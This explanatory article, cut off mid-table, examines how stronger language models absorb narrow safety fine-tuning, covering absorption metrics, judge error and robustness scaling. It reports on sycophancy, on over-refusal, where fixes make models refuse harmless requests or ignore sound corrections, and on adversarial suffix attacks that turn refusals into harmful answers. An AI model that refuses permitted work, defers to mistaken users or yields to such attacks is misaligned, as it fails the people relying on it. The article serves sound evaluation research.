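# Why Stronger Language Models Absorb Narrow Safety Fine-Tuning More Completely

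## Narrow safety fine-tuning and four explanations for its greater effect on stronger models

Narrow safety fine-tuning is a small amount of extra training that a developer gives a language model to correct one type of failure. A common target is sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. The same training often changes a capable model more fully than a less capable one, and there are at least four possible explanations.

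In a hypothetical example, a developer has a small model and a large one, each of which gives in to mistaken users on 60 of 100 test questions. The developer trains both on 300 short dialogues in which a user confidently asserts something false and the assistant politely disagrees. On new questions of the same kind, the small model now gives in 36 times and the large one 6 times. The developer then tries questions that look nothing like the dialogues, such as a programmer saying, a little doubtfully, that a faulty function probably works. Each model failed 60 of these before the training, and now the small model fails 54 and the large one 18.

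The 300 dialogues are a narrow safety fix, and the number of dialogues is its dose. A failure style is a recognisable pattern of unsafe or unreliable behaviour, in this case deferring to a mistaken user. Absorption is the share of a model's earlier failures that the fix removes. On in-style items, which are new questions that resemble the dialogues, absorption was 40% for the small model and 90% for the large one. On neighbouring-style items, which test for the same failure in an unfamiliar form or subject, absorption was 10% and 70%.

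The numbers are made up, but the method comes from *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2023). Wei, Huang and colleagues turned labelled text from 17 public datasets into true and false claims, then wrote prompts in which an invented professor agrees or disagrees with each claim. The professor is sometimes right, so a model cannot do well by always contradicting him. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) applies the same method to SmolLM, a small recent model.

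### How developers train and fine-tune a model

A language model consists of millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In pre-training, the developer adjusts them so that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. The result is a base model. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that a base model completes text and does not follow instructions. If given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

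Post-training is everything the developer does after pre-training to make the model useful and well behaved. One form is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects pairs of a prompt x and a good response y and adjusts the parameters to make y more probable after x. This lowers the loss −log p(y | x), the same kind of quantity that pre-training lowers. The fix with the 300 dialogues is supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces its own responses, and training favours those that earn a high reward. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this contrast.

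Fine-tuning can change every parameter, but developers often prefer to train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which uses fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. For a large weight matrix W, the developer trains two thin matrices, B and A, and the model then runs on W + γBA, where γ is a constant. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers, while its adapter at rank 8 (the rank is the width of the thin matrices) has 65,536.

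Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an AI company's account of its own tests, reports that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium post-training datasets if the developer gets a few details right. A fix trained on a few hundred examples should therefore lose little by using an adapter instead of full fine-tuning. However, adapters complicate comparisons between models of different sizes. Larger models usually have larger matrices, so an adapter of the same rank has more trainable parameters in a larger model.

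### What "stronger" means

People call a model stronger when it has more parameters, when it was pre-trained on more or better data, or when it scores higher on benchmarks, the standard tests of ability. These usually go together, so they are easy to confuse, but a model is stronger in one sense and not another often enough that an explanation that confuses them can fail.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) distinguishes skills such as reasoning, which better training can fit into fewer parameters, from obscure facts, which it cannot. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can match a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. But a model can't work out the founding date of a minor museum by reasoning, so it must have stored the date to give it. Across 100 open models, Li found no sign that newer ones store more such facts for their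 size. Two models with the same benchmark scores but different parameter counts can therefore differ considerably in what they know. If a fix relies on the model recognising false claims, that difference could matter more than the benchmark score.

The amount of pre-training data is also an unreliable measure of a model's strength. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal et al., 2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that scored over 2% worse on several benchmarks after instruction tuning when it was pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2.3 trillion.

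Benchmark scores have a different problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. A model may owe part of a high score to post-training that may also have included examples much like the fix. It would then appear to learn the fix quickly because it had already trained on similar examples.

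The best protection against confusing size with other differences between models is a model ladder, a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way on the same data. Any difference between these models then traces back to size. Outsiders cannot sort the leading commercial models even by size, because their parameter counts are mostly unpublished, as Zhu (2026) points out in *One Capability or Many?*. Comparisons across developers usually have to rely on benchmark results, so "a stronger model" is best taken to mean one with a higher capability score.

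### The capability score and the flat benchmark

A capability score is one number per model that summarises its results on many general benchmarks. The standard recipe comes from Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, who also found that many safety benchmarks track capability closely. Put the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Standardise every column, so that its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Then find the first principal component, the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differ most (the squared weights must add up to 1). A model's capability score is its own value of that sum:

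capability score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w_b zᵢ_b

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's standardised result on benchmark j, and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight. With two positively correlated benchmarks, both weights are about 0.71, and a model one standard deviation above average on each scores 1.41. A score of zero is the average for the models in the table, so scores from different tables are not comparable.

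In Ren and colleagues' table, Llama-3 70B Instruct scores 4.58 and Llama-3 8B Instruct scores 1.10, as one would expect from their sizes. But Falcon 40B Instruct scores 0.54, slightly below Mistral 7B Instruct at 0.72, even though Falcon has more than five times as many parameters.

The first component accounted for about 71% of the variance among the chat models that Ren and colleagues examined, and for 79% in Zhu's July 2026 snapshot of a leaderboard of frontier models. A single score is therefore useful, but a model can still be excellent at code and mediocre elsewhere. Zhu also found that release date explains about half the variation in the leading factor, so a "stronger" model in a mixed collection is quite likely just a newer one.

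Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, offer an alternative for models that have not all taken the same tests. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and fit these so that the expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They acknowledge that no single number captures a model cleanly, but use one for simplicity.

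A flat benchmark is a safety benchmark whose scores are uncorrelated with the capability score across models. The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings and ignores the sizes of the gaps. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models without ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The value is 1 when the two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Here is an invented case with five models, before and after the same fix:

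| Model | Capability rank | Safety rank before | Safety rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The squared rank differences add up to 20 before the fix and 2 afterwards, so ρ rises from 0 to 0.9. The benchmark was flat and now ranks the models almost perfectly by capability, although they all had the same training examples. Flatness concerns only the order of the models, so all five could have done terribly at the start.

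Real benchmarks are rarely so tidy. Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.4 as a low correlation, which is a looser standard than flat. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of models' inclination towards unsafe actions, comes close to flat, with a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general ability. (That figure is a Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves and not the ranks.)

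A handful of models is too few to settle the question. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) measured how well models recognise harmless agent records as harmless. That measure's correlation with MMLU was 0.85 across their first nine models but 0.16 after the set grew to twenty.

### Four explanations

All four explanations predict that the large model will do better in the developer's test, but they answer different questions, so more than one can be true.

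The latent knowledge explanation is that stronger models absorb more of a fix because they already have more of the information and skill that the correct behaviour requires. For example, a model cannot politely correct a mistake unless it recognises the mistake. Wei and colleagues built their training data on similar reasoning. They argued that a model that cannot tell which claims are true cannot learn that truth is independent of the user's opinion, and that the examples will teach it to agree or disagree at random. So they first asked each model about the claims with no opinion attached, and removed the ones it got wrong from its training set.

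Fine-tuning can bring out what a model already has (elicitation) or add what it lacked (teaching). Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that, before fine-tuning, a model with a latent ability can behave the same as a model without it. Equal failure rates at the start, like the 60 out of 100 above, are therefore no evidence of equal knowledge.

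The superficial alignment explanation holds that stronger models absorb narrow safety fine-tuning more completely because pre-training has left them needing a smaller change to behave correctly. It takes its name from the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which says that a model learns nearly everything in pre-training and that alignment only selects the format it uses with users. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) makes "superficial" measurable by finding the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. It treats the program's length as the amount of information the adaptation needs.

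Neither version alone explains a gap between models, because small and large models could both need only a slight adjustment. Explaining the gap also requires separate evidence that the adjustment shrinks as models get stronger.

Stronger models may be more sample-efficient, meaning that they learn more from each of the 300 dialogues. The idea goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates it: for a fixed number of training tokens, a larger model reaches a lower loss. Both papers are about larger models trained on huge bodies of text, so applying the idea here assumes that it also holds for a few hundred dialogues and for "stronger" models in general. If it does, the small model has only learned less so far, and more fine-tuning should help it catch up.

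According to the last explanation, abstraction, stronger models absorb more because they infer a broader rule from the examples. The developer's dialogues fit many rules, including "disagree with anyone who sounds certain" and "judge the claim on its merits, whoever makes it". Both give the right answer in all 300 cases because the user is always confident and always wrong. Only the second, broader rule helps with the programmer, who is wrong about the function but does not sound certain.

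A small amount of data may determine much of what a model learns from narrow safety fine-tuning. Donoway and colleagues show with toy models that a single example can remove much of the uncertainty about the rule behind the data. Broad generalization can also be harmful. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave broadly, but unevenly, on questions far from its training data.

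All four explanations can be true at once. The large model might already know the relevant facts, need only a slight change, complete most of that change within the first fifty dialogues, and learn the general rule. Some explanations also make others more likely, since a model that already knows the facts presumably has less to change, and a smaller change may take fewer examples. But none of them guarantees the rest. A model could know every fact in the test and still learn only to contradict people who sound certain, or it could learn that narrow habit very quickly.

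The four explanations have different practical implications for the developer with the disappointing small model. If the problem is poor sample efficiency, the developer needs more dialogues. If the model lacks the facts, more of the same dialogues may do nothing, or may teach it to disagree at random. If it has learned too narrow a rule, more varied dialogues are worth trying. If it needs a bigger change than the large model does, longer training or a larger adapter might be enough.

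## Measuring how completely a model has absorbed a fix

To measure absorption, a developer tests a model on the same items before and after the fix and counts its failures both times. If F₀ is the failure rate before the fix and F₁ the rate after it, then

absorption = (F₀ − F₁) / F₀

A value of 1 means no failures are left, 0 means the fix changed nothing, and a negative value means the model got worse. In-style and neighbouring-style items need separate figures because an average of the two would depend on how many of each the test contains.

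The test also needs harmless items, on which the fix should change nothing. For a sycophancy fix, these are conversations where the user is right and the model should agree, so a failure is an unwarranted disagreement. Most models start with few such failures, and dividing by a tiny starting rate makes small changes look large (a rise from 1% to 3% is an absorption of −2). The change in percentage points is easier to read for these items.

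### A worked example with four models

The following numbers are invented. Four models, from W (the weakest) to Z (the strongest), receive the same fix, and each starts with the same failure rate on both kinds of item.

| Model | Failures before | In-style failures after | In-style absorption | Neighbouring-style failures after | Neighbouring-style absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 40% | 12% | 0.70 | 34% | 0.15 |
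| X | 38% | 8% | 0.79 | 26% | 0.32 |
| Y | 41% | 5% | 0.88 | 15% | 0.63 |
| Z | 39% | 3% | 0.92 | 8% | 0.79 |

Before the fix, the models rank X, Z, W, Y by pass rate, and the Spearman correlation between pass rate and capability is 0. After the fix, the correlation is 1 on both kinds of item, so the previously flat benchmark now ranks the models by capability.

W, the weakest of the four models, still fails 34% of the neighbouring-style items. A developer who tested only in-style items would probably be satisfied with all four models, since even W has lost 70% of its failures there. The developer would also miss most of the difference between the models, because the gap in absorption between W and Z is 0.22 on in-style items and 0.64 on neighbouring-style items.

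The correlation of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random ordering of four models would match the capability ranking one time in 24. With 200 items of each kind, the rough 95% intervals for in-style absorption are 0.55 to 0.80 for W and 0.65 to 0.87 for X, which overlap too much to conclude that X absorbed more. In neighbouring styles, the intervals are −0.10 to 0.34 for W and 0.66 to 0.88 for Z, so sampling error is unlikely to explain that difference.

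These intervals treat the tests before and after the fix as independent, although both use the same items. A bootstrap handles this better. The developer draws items at random with replacement, keeps each item's results for all models together, and recalculates absorption. Repeating this a few thousand times shows how much the estimate varies.

### The choice of scale

Suppose that one model falls from 40% failures to 4% and another from 10% to 1%. In percentage points, the first gained four times as much (36 against 9). In absorption they tie at 0.90. A third option is to use the odds of failure, F/(1 − F), and measure the fall in their logarithm:

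log-odds gain = ln[F₀/(1 − F₀)] − ln[F₁/(1 − F₁)]

On this scale the first model scores slightly higher, at 2.77 against 2.40, because its odds of failing fell by a factor of 16 and the second model's fell by a factor of 11.

The scales can also rank the same two results differently. A fall from 40% to 10% is larger than a fall from 10% to 2% in percentage points (30 against 8) and in log-odds (1.79 against 1.69), but smaller in absorption (0.75 against 0.80). Anyone who chooses the scale after seeing the results can therefore choose which result ranks higher.

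Absorption is a sensible default because it shows how much of the old problem is left, which is what a developer needs to know in practice. Its weakness is that it depends on counting failures rather than successes. The two models in the first example tie when failures are counted, but their pass rates rose from 60% to 96% and from 90% to 99%, which are relative gains of 60% and 10%. The change in log-odds is the same size whether one counts failures or successes.

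If the models start with equal failure rates, all three scales put them in the same order, so it helps to choose items on which the models start roughly level, as W, X, Y and Z do. Even there, Y and Z both improve by exactly 36 points in style and differ only on the other two scales. The developer should choose the items on one run and measure F₀ on a fresh one. A model that answers with some randomness will pass a few of the items it failed last time, even without training, and if F₀ came from the first run, those passes would count as absorption.

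Absorption is hard to measure on any scale when failure rates are low. If a model fails 4 items out of 100 before the fix and 2 after it, absorption is 0.50, but one more failure after the fix would make it 0.25. If the model fails none after the fix, absorption is 1 and the log-odds gain is infinite, although a model with a true failure rate of 3% could produce the same result. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, had a similar problem with refusal rates of 0 and 1 and used a log-linear correction, which adds half a case to the count and one to the total. The correction keeps the log-odds finite, but it can't recover differences that the test missed because it was too easy. When several strong models are within an item or two of zero failures, the developer needs harder items.

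### Random variation between training runs

The intervals above account only for the choice of test items. Fine-tuning also involves randomness, such as the order in which the model sees the examples, which is controlled by a number called the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested how much such trivial details could change a safety result. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two general instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs (passes through the data), which gave 150 checkpoints, including some from additional experiments. They then measured how often each checkpoint complied with the 440 unsafe requests in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench.

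In the most extreme case, the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. A nine-point spread centred on model W's 34% would put its neighbouring-style absorption anywhere from 0.04 to 0.26. Fraser and colleagues used ordinary instruction data rather than a safety fix, so the spread for a fix of 300 dialogues could be larger or smaller, and a single run isn't enough to tell which.

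They also tested one model repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how random each reply is). Results generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama model told off a user for requesting an insulting message about Asian students, and on another attempt wrote a xenophobic one. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average and had no discernible effect on Mistral. A comparison of two models at a single temperature could therefore partly reflect how each responds to that setting.

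### Models that refuse or disagree with everything

A model would have an absorption of 1 if it refused every request, since it would never help with a harmful one. The same is true of a model that contradicts every user and so never gives in to a mistaken one. Only the harmless items would reveal these problems.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Afterwards, the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models responded safely to more than 90% of harmful requests, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 75%. This looks like a difference in absorption, but the training also pushed refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, above 20%. Refusals of both kinds of request rose together as training went on. XSTest and OR-Bench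 are collections of these harmless requests, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits both wrongful refusals and harmful compliance.

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell better judgement from a greater readiness to refuse. Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and A the share of harmless ones. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(A)

c = −½[z(H) + z(A)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A higher d′ means that the model separates the two kinds of request better. A lower c means that it refuses more readily, whatever the request.

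Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 60% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones before a fix, and 90% and 27% after it. Its failure rate on harmful requests falls from 40% to 10%, an absorption of 0.75. But d′ barely changes, from 1.90 to 1.89, while c falls from 0.70 to −0.33, so the fix made the model refuse more without making it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

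Gupta and Tanwisuth applied these formulas to 13 models under different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. After adjusting for other factors, they found that the type of prompt accounted for 29% of the remaining variation in c but only 8% in d′. They changed the prompts and not the weights, so fine-tuning may have different effects. Still, their results show that a refusal rate can change without much change in discrimination.

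Training against sycophancy can make a model stubborn, much as safety training can make it over-refuse. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep correct answers when a user pushes back without giving a reason, then tested whether the models would still correct wrong answers when shown good evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, the trained Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers 53.7 points less often when given a reference note. The loss outweighed the gain, yet the training would have looked successful if only sycophancy had been measured.

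The same problem affects comparisons between models that have had no special training. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so following it was often the better choice. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but it also changes its answers much less in general.

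Ma and colleagues measure how often a model gives in only on questions it first answered correctly. This is reasonable, since a model can't abandon a correct answer it never gave, but it means that each model is tested on different questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and things, Llama-3.1-8B answered 35.1% correctly and Gemma-3-4B 21.8%. The stronger model's set probably includes harder questions, on which it may give in more easily. A developer can check for this by also reporting results on the questions that every model first answered correctly.

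### Garbled output

Fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to write ordinary replies, and automatic scoring is unreliable on the damaged replies. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion on five harmless datasets. For each combination of model and dataset, they trained with four adapter settings for five epochs each and tested the resulting models on 1,840 unsafe requests. They scored the replies automatically with Llama Guard 3, which labels a reply safe or unsafe, and the SORRY-Bench judge, which labels whether the model complied.

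Two of the datasets teach short answers, a single letter in ARC and True or False in BoolQ. After training on them, models often answered the safety questions in the same format. When a user asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder, a Llama model trained on BoolQ replied "FALSE", and Llama Guard labelled the reply unsafe. After training on ARC, measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7% for the smaller Qwen model and from 6.8% to 35.8% for the larger one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard was misclassifying a loss of capability as a loss of safety. Under the SORRY-Bench judge's instructions, a stray word would count as not complying because it does nothing to fulfil the request. The same reply can therefore raise or lower a failure rate depending on the judge.

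On Alpaca, where the answers are free-form text, the harmfulness and compliance scores agreed more closely for larger models. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama they often moved in opposite directions, with harmfulness falling between the first and fifth epochs while compliance rose overall. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suspect that smaller models write less coherent replies, which makes the judges less reliable. If they are right, judging errors could make a small model appear to have absorbed more or less of a fix than it has, which matters for comparisons across sizes.

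The results also depended on the test questions. After training on school mathematics problems, the larger Llama model was less harmful than the original on SORRY-Bench's requests but more harmful on another benchmark's.

A sycophancy fix made of complete dialogues is less likely to do this kind of damage than training on single letters, but a fix made of hundreds of nearly identical refusals might. The quickest check is to read a few dozen replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend always reporting perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model (they used GPT-2). High perplexity suggests incoherence. Giving garbled replies their own label would also help, so that they count as neither passes nor failures.

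### Judge error

Even when the replies are coherent, judges make mistakes, and these do not cancel out. Let s be the share of real failures that a judge catches (its sensitivity) and t the share of acceptable replies that it passes (its specificity). A model with a true failure rate F will have a measured rate of

M = sF + (1 − t)(1 − F)

*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models safer, compares a judge's verdicts with human labels on 500 replies. The verdicts matched the labels on 90.8% of them. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe replies but also 43 of the 314 safe ones, so s is 0.98 and t is 0.86. With this judge, a model that never failed would appear to fail about 14% of the time.

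Among the four invented models, that judge would lower Z's measured in-style absorption from 0.92 to 0.65 and W's from 0.70 to 0.50. The gap would shrink from 0.22 to 0.15, even though the judge treats both models alike. A failure rate that levels off well above zero in every strong model is a reason to suspect judge error.

Comparisons between models become less reliable if the judge is more accurate for one model than for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. By the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, it was 12.7 points less accurate, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers (s + t − 1 was 0.09, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect) and considerably better on Qwen's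 (0.38).

The standard correction solves the formula above for F:

F = (M + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects for judge error and gives intervals that reflect uncertainty in both the test items and the human-labelled sample. But using one estimate of s and t for every model is risky. In Fiedler's case, correcting with a shared estimate put Gemma 33.0 points behind, even further from the truth.

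A developer who wants to compare absorption should therefore collect human labels for each model both before and after the fix. The labels from after the fix matter because the fix may change the style of the replies in ways that influence the judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that surface features such as apologies, which often accompany refusals, can change judges' safety verdicts. A judge could therefore wrongly conclude that a model had absorbed the fix when it had only learned to apologise before doing the wrong thing.

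### One learning rate for every size

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. A rate that suits one model but not another will make the second look like a poor learner. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with an ordinary adapter peaked at 77.6% with a rate near 0.0002, and fell to 66.2% at 0.00005 and 61.1% at 0.0005. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that several variants of LoRA all peaked at about the same performance once each had a suitable rate, although one variant needed a rate more than ten times lower than ordinary LoRA's.

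The best evidence suggests that adapters don't need a different learning rate for each model size. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested nine models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on four customer datasets. The best adapter rate was about 0.001 at every size, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Using 0.001 everywhere worked almost as well as tuning the rate for each case. At 0.003, training became unstable, mostly in the larger models, and in 16 runs the 8-billion-parameter Llama ended up no better than before training. A shared rate that is too high can therefore hide or even reverse a real advantage of larger models.

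O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples and chose learning rates by the loss on held-out text. Training on a 300-dialogue fix takes far fewer steps, and the rate with the lowest loss may not remove the most failures. Their best rate is also five times the one in *One Rate Is Not Enough*, so a recommended rate doesn't transfer reliably between set-ups. It is safer to try several rates on every model, choose among them on separate validation items, and plot absorption against the rate. If a small model's curve is still rising at the edge of the range, the range was too narrow to test it fairly.

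### What to report

A reader needs at least the following to judge a claim that one model absorbed more of a fix than another:

- The number of items and the failure rates before and after the fix, for each model and for in-style, neighbouring-style and harmless items separately. Absorption can be worked out from these, but they can't be worked out from absorption.
- Whether the order of the models stays the same in percentage points and in log-odds.
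- Results from several training seeds per model (Fraser and colleagues used five), with the spread as well as the average.
- A 95% interval for each absorption figure and for each difference between models, with a note on whether it covers the choice of items, the seeds, the judge's errors or all of these.
- The dose, the number of epochs, the batch size, the adapter's rank if there is one, and every learning rate tried on each model.
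- The system prompt, the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the measured trade-off between sycophancy and self-correction depends on how much a model may write before it answers.
- The judge's name and instructions, and its sensitivity and specificity for each model before and after the fix.
- The share of garbled replies and the perplexity of the output.

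## Checking that stronger models really absorb more

To check that stronger models absorb more of a narrow safety fix, a developer would ideally apply the same fix to models of increasing strength and compare each one's failures before and after. The closest test across a wide range of model sizes concerns robustness, a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has tampered with its input.

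### A controlled test with tampered inputs

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained language models of many sizes to resist attacks. They mainly used Pythia, a family of ten models that its developers pre-trained on the same 300 billion tokens. They replaced each model's output layer with one that chooses between two labels, which gave them classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They also used Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family whose developer has not released its training data.

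Each classifier first learned one of six tasks from up to 20,000 ordinary examples. Two were ordinary language tasks, spotting spam and telling whether a film review was positive. Two asked which of a pair of assistant replies was more helpful or more harmless. The last two were artificial: checking whether two passwords matched and deciding which of two words was longer.

An attack then added a short string of mostly meaningless text to an input, chosen to change the classifier's answer. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that the attack made wrong, so it serves as a failure rate. Excluding inputs that the classifier already got wrong avoids mistaking a lack of ability for a lack of robustness. This works well for spam, where the smallest and largest Pythia models both classified at least 98% of ordinary emails correctly and so faced nearly the same test. It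 works less well for harmlessness, where the smallest model was right only 59% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, some of its correct ones must have been lucky guesses, which an attack would easily overturn.

Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on word length. In Qwen2.5, size seemed to help on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

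### Fewer rounds, but no faster improvement

Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, in which a developer attacks a model, adds the attacked inputs to the training data with their correct labels, and retrains it. In each round they added 200 newly attacked inputs to a pool and trained on 1,000 examples. In the first round, 200 of these came from the pool, rising to 800 from the fourth round onwards, and the rest were ordinary examples.

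The training worked at every model size. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually held steady or improved, so the models did not become robust by getting worse at the task.

Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation to reach the same robustness. The computation needed for a training step grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a round for the largest Pythia classifier takes about 1,500 times as much as the same round for the smallest. A developer would therefore prefer the larger model when short of examples and the smaller one when short of computing resources.

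This is the best controlled evidence that larger models get more out of safety training, but in the same experiments Howe and colleagues also found that large and small models benefited proportionally. Where a large model started with an advantage, it kept it but did not widen it.

The two results may seem to conflict, but a head start is enough to produce both. Suppose that, for each of two invented models, adversarial training cuts the odds of a successful attack to a tenth every five rounds:

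| Model | Attack success before | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Absorption after 5 rounds | First round below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90% | 47% | 8% | 0.47 | 12th |
| Large | 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.82 | 7th |

The models improve at exactly the same rate in log-odds. The large one gets below 5% five rounds sooner, and has absorbed far more after five rounds, only because it started from a better point. Anyone who looked only at those two columns would wrongly conclude that it learns better.

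The rounds also differed by model size. Howe and colleagues gave the largest Pythia model 5 rounds and the smallest 60, so that they spent a similar amount of computation on each model. During each run, they made the search for successful attacks more thorough, increasing it from 8 steps to 64. By the third round, the largest model was therefore training on attacks found with about 42 steps, and the smallest on attacks found with about 11. If harder examples teach more, part of the large model's advantage per round came from better training data.

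Adversarial training also trains each model on different examples, namely attacks that worked against it, whereas a developer making a narrow safety fix with 300 dialogues would give every model the same ones. The experiment therefore shows how models of different sizes respond to the same procedure, and is only indirect evidence of how they would respond to the same examples.

### Defence against unfamiliar attacks

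Howe and colleagues also tried something close to neighbouring-style items, by changing the attack after training.

In training, the meaningless string always came at the end of the input. When the string was instead placed about 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their robustness. Small ones improved more slowly as training went on, and some stopped improving. When the string was at the beginning, no model of any size could reliably resist it, although that test used only one seed because it was expensive.

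The model size needed to handle the string in its new position also depended on the task. Even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, could do it on spam, but not on the harder harmlessness task.

These results suggest that the gap between small and large models is easiest to see on items that differ moderately from the training examples. Small models can also handle items that are very similar to those examples, and even large models fail on items that are very different. A developer who finds no gap on one set of items should try both more similar and less similar sets before concluding that there is none.

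Size did not help with every change of attack between training and testing. After training on a strong attack, models of all sizes also resisted a different, weaker one, in proportion to how well they resisted the original. When models were trained on a weak attack made of random text and tested on a strong one, small models gained more resistance than large ones. Attack success against the small models fell from above 95% to below 75%.

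Howe and colleagues suspect that the small models relied on simpler methods, so seeing some inputs with odd endings was enough to help them. The larger models needed more sophisticated examples. If the same is true of sycophancy, training on very obvious cases could help a weak model more than a strong one. The starting points differed here too, and a model that fails almost every time has more room to improve.

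### Safety-trained chat models from one family

Howe and colleagues also tested the chat versions of Qwen2.5, which had already received safety training from their developer. They gave each model harmful requests, picked out the ones it refused, and measured how often an attack turned the refusal into an answer. This time robustness rose steadily with size, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

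Howe and colleagues believe this happened because larger models learn more from each example of safety training. As evidence, they contrast these models with the classifiers, which had no safety training and showed no consistent trend. They also point out that large classifiers needed fewer rounds of adversarial training.

The inference is reasonable, but they did not run this test on the same models before and after safety training. The task also changed from choosing a label to writing a reply, which could matter as much as the safety training did. Models of different sizes may not have received the same safety training either.

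The models also faced different sets of requests, since the smallest refused only 56% of requests before the attack and the largest refused 98%. This probably made the smallest model look more robust than it is, because the requests it refused were likely the easiest to refuse. The real difference in robustness may therefore be larger than the measured one.

### Base models and chat models

If stronger models absorb more from safety training, the effect should be visible in released models. Base models have had no safety training and most chat models have had some, so safety benchmark scores should correlate more strongly with capability among chat models than among base models.

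Ren and colleagues calculated both correlations in 2024, using 27 base models and 26 chat models from that period. These are some of their results, scored so that a positive number means stronger models did better:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
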